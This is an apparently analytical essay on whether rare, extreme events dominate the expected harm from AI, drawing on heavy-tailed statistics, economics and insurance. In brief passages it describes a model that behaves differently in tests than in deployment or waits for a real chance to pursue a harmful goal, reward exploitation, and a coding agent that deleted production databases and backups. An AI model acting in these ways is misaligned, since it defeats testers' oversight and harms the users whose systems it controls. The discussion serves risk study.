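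ARC suggests treating a *red team*, a group that tries to make a model fail, as a random process for producing inputs, and estimating the chance that this process finds a catastrophic input, even if it has not found one yet. This estimate accounts for attackers who adapt in the same way as the red team, but others may have more time or better ideas. If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test is also a poor guide to its behaviour after deployment.

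Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can update the forecast as users' queries change. This would help with gradual changes but would give little warning of a new attack that works on the first attempt.

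## Whether extreme events dominate the risk from AI

The case for concentrating AI safety work on rare disasters often rests on an argument like this:

1. The harms from AI are heavy-tailed.
2. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from extreme events.
3. Tests of average performance miss those events.
4. Safety work should therefore focus on extreme events.

Each step can fail separately. A tail can be heavy even when moderate losses make up most of the total, and a large share of the expected harm may be hard to prevent.

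### Wars, epidemics and cyber attacks

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a major war or pandemic, so the evidence for the first premise comes mainly from other fields. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) and *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) fitted power laws to war deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) did the same for epidemics. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counted the personal records lost in each data breach. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) counted the victims of cyber events that hit several organisations at once.

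| Harm | Source | Tail exponent a | How many times rarer an event is if it is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Deaths in armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Deaths in epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| Personal records lost per breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.7 | 5 |
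| Victims per shared cyber event, 2020–2024 | Henderson and colleagues | 0.7–0.85 | 5–7 |

All these exponents are below 1, so the means would be infinite if the power laws had no upper limit. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists similar exponents for financial losses, with 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, but only two significantly.

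The estimate for epidemics is the most disputed. It relies on 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and its standard error allows any exponent from about 0.4 to 1.7. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same data. The power law was competitive with the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its fitted exponent kept rising as Corral raised the minimum size of the epidemics included.

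This dispute has only a modest effect on the second premise. If Corral's log-normal distribution is cut off at 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020, about half of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill at least 770 million people. For a power law with a = 0.62 and the same limit, the share is about 60%. Both figures rely on extrapolating far beyond the largest epidemic on record.

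The cyber estimate uses the number of victims as a proxy for economic loss, because the insurance claims did not record losses in full. Henderson and colleagues used a language model to find more than 150 shared events among the claims, and ranked them by number of victims. All four of the known billion-dollar events in the period were among the top ten. But if ten times as many victims typically meant only five times the loss, a tail exponent of 0.8 for victims would become 1.14 for losses, and the mean loss would be finite.

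Clauset also tested whether the decades after the Second World War were unusually peaceful. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003. If the risk of war never changed, a record like the one since 1823 would have a 62% chance of containing a period at least that quiet. The pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. If AI disasters have a similar distribution, we could learn little about the risk from a few decades without one.

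### Why some disasters keep growing

The analogies are more useful when harm from AI would grow in the same way. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses annual death counts from 1946 to 2008 to show that fighting could become ten or even 100 times deadlier from one year to the next, and that decreases of the same size were about as common. A model without such escalation could not reproduce the largest wars. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, which limited their size, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

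An AI-assisted cyber attack or engineered pathogen could also spread, so the tail exponents for cyber attacks and epidemics are reasonable starting points for estimating those harms. They are a poor basis for estimating the harm from a chatbot that gives one person bad advice, because that harm does not spread.

When several kinds of harm are combined, the kind with the heaviest tail determines the shape of the combined tail at large enough harms, even if that kind is rare. AI harm as a whole could therefore be heavy-tailed even if nearly every type of incident is not. How much the heaviest-tailed kind adds to expected harm cannot be determined from the tail's shape alone, because it also depends on how often that kind occurs.

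### The missing data on AI losses

Nobody appears to have published a fitted distribution of losses from AI incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The tracker rates severity in ordered categories for ten types of harm, because numerical figures are often missing or inconsistent. A language model assigns the ratings from reports submitted by the public and experts, according to MIT's *incident overview*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for a federal incident database to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses.

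The closest substitute for data on real losses is data on wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 21 open-weight language models 10,000 questions each and had other models rate the severity of the errors from 0 to 4. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model's error severities. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were severe.

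Wang summarises each tail by a slope b, where the number of errors of severity m or higher falls as 10^(−bm). The slope is 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. If each point on the scale meant ten times as much harm, b would equal the tail exponent a, and DeepSeek's exponent would be below 1. If each point only doubled the harm, the exponents would be 2.2 and 3.7. We therefore cannot settle the first premise from severity ratings unless we know how much harm each level represents.

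Some researchers have proposed using expert judgement to estimate the risk of extreme events from AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from a known distribution for a similar system without AI, such as a mechanical warehouse picker. With a small probability ε, it replaces an outcome from that distribution with a draw from a heavy-tailed one. Experts choose ε and the heavy-tailed distribution's shape parameter ξ.

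Whether extreme events dominate the risk can depend on ξ, which sets how heavy the tail is. Suppose ordinary losses average 1, the probability ε of an extreme loss is 0.001, and extreme losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of 100. Extreme losses then add 0.2 to the mean at ξ = 0.5 and 1 at ξ = 0.9. At ξ = 1 the mean is infinite, however small ε is. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails, which is that AI systems may jump suddenly into more dangerous behaviour, but it also notes the lack of data.

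In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see early signs of a worsening tail. They estimate that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. But the worst cases became more serious between 2022 and 2025. A prominent case in 2022 involved an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false AI-generated statements, alleging that they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

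The worst cases can get larger without the tail becoming heavier, because the largest of n draws from the same distribution grows as n^(1/a). With a = 0.7, four times as many incidents would make the largest about seven times as large. The increase in these examples is much greater, but they are a few well-publicised cases. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers make little effort to control them.

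### Losses with an upper limit

Real losses have limits, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Extreme events may still dominate the average loss, as with Wentworth's fire insurer.

Suppose losses follow a power law from a minimum of 1 up to a maximum of M, with none above M. The share of the expected loss that comes from losses between M/10 and M is

(M^(1−a) − (M/10)^(1−a)) / (M^(1−a) − 1).

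When a is below 1 and M is large, this is close to 1 − 10^(−(1−a)). The table uses a maximum one million times the minimum.

| Tail exponent a | Share of expected loss from the top factor of ten in size | Chance that a given loss is that large | Increase in expected loss if the maximum is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 1 in 460 | 216% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1 in 4,000 | 101% |
| 1 | 17% | 1 in 110,000 | 17% |
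| 1.5 | 0.2% | 1 in 33 million | 0.1% |

At a = 0.5, the largest events dominate despite the limit. Their share rises from 68% to 84% if losses that would exceed M count as M instead. At a = 1.5, the distribution is still heavy-tailed, but the largest events contribute almost none of the expected loss. The second premise therefore does not follow from the first. It holds only if the tail exponent is below about 1 and the power law continues almost up to the maximum.

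A limit can also be far above anything in the data. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by fitting a tail bounded by the world's population. Above their main threshold, the average death toll for wars under this fit is about twice the recorded average. The corresponding ratio for epidemics is about 1.4.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic risks from climate change could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His argument applies to any sufficiently uncertain catastrophe.

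The starting assumption is that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. If consumption falls by a factor of e^L, the value of one more unit rises by a factor of e^(ηL), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a fall to a tenth of today's level makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much.

L is unknown, and even if it is normally distributed, people must estimate its variance from limited data. Under standard assumptions, averaging over the variances that could have produced the data gives a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail. E[e^(ηL)] is then infinite, for the same reason that the entropic objective is infinite when losses are heavy-tailed. Taken literally, this *dismal theorem* means that society should give up almost any amount of present consumption to guarantee a little more in the future. Weitzman avoided the infinity by limiting how bad a catastrophe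 could be, but the answer then depended heavily on the limit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A utility function of −1/c meets the second condition, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Under this function, a one-in-a-billion chance of falling to a billionth of today's consumption is as bad as a certain loss of half of today's consumption. People routinely accept small risks of death, so few seem to have such preferences.

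Nordhaus also stressed that society can learn and change course before the worst happens. How well this reply applies to AI depends on how much warning people would get. A gradual increase in fraud leaves time to build new defences, but a sudden loss of control might not.

### Very small probabilities

If harm has no upper limit, anyone can offset a tiny probability by imagining a large enough loss. A limit removes this problem in principle. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 8 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. But if the loss also includes 10^16 people who would have lived in the future, the one-in-a-billion chance means 10 million expected lost lives. The conclusion then depends on which lives to count and on a probability that nobody can measure.

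*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, argues that people worried about AI are too reluctant to give very low probabilities. It rejects the intuition that if one disaster has happened, an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger must have at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that in many large systems, probabilities are close to 0 or 1 except within a narrow range of conditions.

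The coin example depends on independence. If there is a 1% chance that someone has supplied only two-headed coins, the chance of all heads never falls below 1%, however many coins there are. Knowing that the probability of an event in a large system is near 0 or 1 also does not help unless we know which.

The essay also appeals to the fact that past scientific and industrial revolutions eventually slowed down. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the length of tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every four months, so AI progress had not yet slowed. It might still slow before AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but past revolutions do not show when that would happen.

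The deeper disagreement is about errors in reasoning. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the real risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. The essay replies that critics must offer contrary evidence or identify a specific flaw, not just point to a general possibility of error. This is reasonable, since the one-in-1,000 figure also needs a justification. One reader met this demand by listing specific routes to disaster, such as training that produces a harmful goal or someone deliberately building a destructive system, and adding up their small probabilities.

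### Mistakes and competent misaligned action

The third premise is easy to defend for rare accidents, which ordinary tests usually miss. It is less clear that an existential catastrophe would be an accident of this kind.

In the comments on *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth's main critic agrees that AI systems will probably make mistakes, perhaps bad enough to cost lives, but denies that the worst risks resemble a long tail of situations:

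1. A random mistake is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, so the AI system would have to be trying to cause one.
2. To succeed, it would have to generalise very well, since it could not have learned from an earlier existential catastrophe.
3. A system that generalises that well should also handle rare situations well, or at least learn from them.

The critic then raises the counterargument that a system's capabilities might generalise to new situations while its alignment does not. Such a system would skilfully pursue the wrong goal in those situations. Wentworth agrees that this is roughly the right objection, and distinguishes between a system that has a good model of what people want and one built to act on that model.

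Wentworth supports the objection with an extreme case. An AI system with unlimited data and computing power could make the best possible predictions about the world, but its designers would still have to specify what it should do with them. Wentworth expects that instruction to go wrong in a long tail of corner cases. Better predictions would not correct a mistaken instruction or a source of data that misrepresented human values.

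The critic accepts that this could happen but finds the long-tail argument less persuasive about motivation than about capability. People can often explain a new task to someone else, who soon does it well or recognises when the risk of error is too high. A capable AI system would presumably have the same general knowledge and reasoning ability.

Wentworth and the critic mostly agree by the end. Wentworth thinks good prediction has a strong chance of being enough for alignment in practice, and puts the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more, but knows of no model that predicts when it would fail. The critic sees the argument as a reason not to be confident in safety, rather than as a prediction of disaster.

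The distinction affects what testers should do. Suppose a model pursues a harmful goal only when it has a good chance of success, and ordinary tests never offer that chance. The model would never fail these tests, however many the testers ran, but could fail almost every time a real opportunity arose. The third premise is still true, but a larger random sample would not solve the problem. Testers would have to create realistic opportunities or examine the model's internal workings.

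Reward exploitation can also be systematic. If training teaches a model to exploit an error in its reward, the behaviour may be common wherever the same opportunity exists, even if it was once extremely rare.

### One failure in every copy

Frequent small harms, rare accidents and failures shared by many copies affect total harm in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives examples of the first two. The FBI received reports of $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2025. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old.

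The fraud total shows that frequent harms can matter as much as some disasters. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a cyber event costing $100 billion to $250 billion should occur about once every 206 years, which averages $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year. This estimate covers all cyber events of that size, whether or not they involve AI. But if their power law holds for larger losses, events ten times larger are only five to seven times rarer, so they add 1.4 to 2 times as much to the annual average. Whether disasters outweigh ordinary fraud therefore depends on how far the power law extends.

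If every copy of a model fails at once, the total harm can be extreme even when the harm per copy is small. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of $1,000 on a given day. The expected total is $1,000 a day whether or not their failures are related. If the copies fail independently, a day with ten or more failures happens about once in 25,000 years. If they share a fault and always fail together, the loss is $1 billion on one day in a million and zero on the rest.

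A study of one copy could measure the size and frequency of its losses perfectly and still not distinguish these cases, because they differ in whether the copies fail together. Developers have to investigate that separately. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments rely on three model providers, and that three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents use. They compare the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update caused tens of billions of dollars in losses in the United States.

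Copies of different models can also fail together if they use the same service. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models the chance of such a common loss as 1 − e^(−sm), where m is the expected number of incidents and s is the chance that an incident disrupts the service. With 1,000 expected incidents and s = 0.001, the chance of a common loss is 63%, although 99.9% of incidents remain isolated.

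If the same input makes every copy of a system fail, one test that includes it can reveal the problem, and one update can fix every copy. But an update can also introduce a fault into all of them at once. Releasing updates in stages and keeping a different system in reserve would reduce the number of copies that fail together.

### Where to direct safety work

Even if extreme events cause most of the expected harm, an hour of work may prevent more harm if spent on other problems. If extreme events account for 90% of expected harm, a project that reduces that harm by a thousandth prevents less than one that reduces the remaining 10% by a twentieth.

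Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research should aim to limit worst-case harm and report evidence about it, instead of relying on average scores. In a pilot review of ten papers, Navaie found that the four on red-teaming or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while the six on RLHF or interpreting models' internal workings did not. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is too small to give reliable percentages.

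Much of this proposal would be worthwhile even if AI harm were not heavy-tailed. Wang's results show that an average error rate can hide differences in severity, and reporting those differences would help users choose between models. Navaie's stricter recommendation is harder to apply. It treats any non-zero chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis has reduced it. Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free trials. Navaie accepts that alignment researchers cannot calculate an equivalent figure.

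Work on familiar failures sometimes reduces the worst ones too. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which anaesthetists and insurers pooled malpractice claims and used them to improve safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Ordinary and severe failures presumably shared causes in this case. A model that deliberately waited for an opportunity to cause harm would leave no comparable record of smaller failures.

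Another approach is to limit the damage after a failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They regard AI as transformative and expect rapid progress, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. Better backups, faster software repairs and stronger public health systems could reduce harm from several causes, including some that nobody has predicted.

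Limits on the largest possible loss are more valuable when the tail is heavier. In the capped power law with a = 0.5, making the largest possible loss ten times smaller cuts the expected loss by 68%, whereas halving the frequency of every loss would cut it by 50%. With a = 1.5, the same reduction in the largest possible loss cuts the expected loss by only 0.2%. Clauset and colleagues' data on civil wars suggest that something can stop disasters from growing, but do not show what. Reactions to a disaster can also make it larger. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster causing $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers then withdrew their cover.

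Resilience would help least if an AI system could disable the institutions meant to respond. Developers would have to prevent that kind of failure before deployment, even if they could not estimate its probability.
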